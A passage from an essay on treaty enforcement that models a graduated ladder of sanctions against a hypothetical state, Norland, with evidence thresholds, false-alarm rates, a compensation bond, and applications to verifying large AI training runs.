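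An enforcer that froze reserves within hours of an alarm, without a demand or an offer of talks, would be hard to fit into these rules. A fine for a past breach would not fit either, because it is a punishment. States could still agree to both in a treaty, since the commentary allows special rules to replace the general ones. World Trade Organization members, for example, have agreed to get its authorisation before they retaliate against a proven breach. Unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid, are outside the rules and could serve as early steps without special permission.

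### A ladder with numbers

A treaty could combine these ideas in a ladder of penalties, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. The numbers below are invented and use the same unit as the earlier deterrence examples, in which a year of cheating is worth 10 to Norland. The monitor again detects 80% of violations and has a false alarm rate of 5% a year.

| Step | Probability of a breach required | Earliest start after the alarm | Cost to Norland |
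|---|---|---|---|
| Private query and inspection | 20% | At once | 0.2 |
| Suspended benefits | 50% | 14 days | 2 |
| Frozen reserves | 80% | 60 days | 5 |
| Fine | 95% | 180 days | 10 |

Norland has a right of reply before every step after the query. It can answer the charge by admitting inspectors, and the case moves to the next step only if the inspectors do not clear Norland. The checks might start with a site visit, followed by tests of samples at neutral laboratories and then a review by outside experts. Suppose each check clears 80% of innocent states and 10% of guilty ones. A guilty state is then 4.5 times as likely as an innocent one to fail a check.

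If Norland has a 2% chance of cheating in a given year, an alarm raises the probability of a breach to about 25%, enough for the query. Failing one, two and three checks raises it to about 60%, 87% and 97%, which is enough for each later step. The chance of reaching each step in a year would be:

| Step | If Norland complies | If Norland cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Private query and inspection | 5% | 80% |
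| Suspended benefits | 1% | 72% |
| Frozen reserves | 0.2% | 65% |
| Fine | 0.04% | 58% |

The treaty would also need a bond to compensate the wrongly accused. Every member would pay a deposit into a fund before any dispute arose. If a check cleared Norland, the fund would repay 80% of its documented losses. If another state had made the accusation, the money would come first from that state's deposit. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) describes a similar idea as "hostages for performance", meaning something valuable that a party puts at risk to back its promise.

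To find Norland's average loss, multiply the cost of each step by the chance of reaching it, and add the results. For comparison, the table includes an enforcer without a ladder that imposes a single penalty of 14 after every alarm:

| Design | Average yearly loss if Norland complies | Average yearly loss if Norland cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Single penalty of 14 | 0.70 | 11.2 |
| Ladder | 0.044 | 10.7 |
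| Ladder with bond | 0.014 | 10.2 |

All three designs deter cheating by making it cost Norland over 10 more than complying. The ladder reduces the average harm to an innocent Norland by about 94%, and the bond removes two-thirds of what is left. An innocent Norland would pay the single penalty about once every 20 years but reach the fine only about once every 2,500 years.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from the checks. If they cleared only half of innocent states, failing the first check would raise the probability of a breach to only about 37%. The enforcer could then never suspend benefits, and states would gain by cheating. The calculation also assumes that the checks make independent errors. If a rival staged a breach that fooled all three checks, Norland would face every sanction on the ladder and lose 17.2, more than under the single penalty.

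### Where a ladder could fail

Graduated sanctions that take six months to escalate are too slow if a violator can benefit from a breach within a week. Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. If monitors detected a secret run only after its developers had trained and copied the model, the other side would learn of it too late to respond. Daley therefore calls for chips or data centres to report their use during training, a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated consequences such as closer inspection or suspended access to the other side's market.

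This proposal would speed up detection and the early steps without making the final penalty harsher. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, suggests monitoring power-grid data, chip exports and patterns of cloud use to trigger automatic inspections when computing activity looks anomalous. An enforcer could also order a pause in a suspicious training run. Engineers can save a partly trained model and resume later, so a mistaken pause would only waste time and leave chips idle. If the chips cost $1 million a day, a ten-day pause would cost $10 million. The bond would repay $8 million of that, but it could not restore a lost lead over a competitor.

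Faster checks would also expose more secrets. Daley wants monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what inspectors collected and kept. No one knows whether this would work against a determined government. Delay matters less for a nuclear test because the test is over before any penalty could stop it, but investigators still have to collect evidence before it decays.

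Mild early steps may also fail to deter. If a state could end the case by returning to compliance, Norland could cheat, keep the gain and stop before the enforcer suspended any benefits, so the threat of frozen reserves would hardly matter. To prevent this, the fine should still apply after the breach ends. Raising the fine from 10 to 17 would deter Norland even if it avoided the suspension and the freeze by stopping early. This would add only about 0.003 a year to the average loss of a compliant state, because innocent states rarely reach the fine. The mild punishment in Ambrus and Greiner's first experiment had no such final step.

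Compensation creates an incentive to cheat. Norland could trigger a false alarm at one of its own sites, let inspectors clear it and claim the money. Repaying only 80% of losses makes this unprofitable if claims are honest, but a state that overstated its losses by more than 25% would still profit. Independent auditors would have to check the claims, and the common fund could refuse to pay a state that had tampered with a sensor or delayed an inspection. Neither rule would stop a government that mainly wanted to discredit the enforcer. Making accusers pay for mistakes could also deter poorer states from reporting good evidence, so the fund should pay the compensation when a mistaken accusation was made in good faith.

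Compensation cannot repair some of the harm a mistaken sanction causes. Freezing a country's reserves can cause a run on its currency or a shortage of imported medicine, and people may die before inspectors clear their government. The treaty could exempt money for food and medicine, and freeze only part of the reserves at first. It could also exclude physical attacks and the destruction of equipment from the automatic ladder of sanctions, so that a government would have to decide on them and answer for the result. Supporters of the draft superintelligence treaty could object that only an attack may stop some projects in time. That is a reason to prepare for a fast human decision, but a mistaken attack would still be just as hard to repair.
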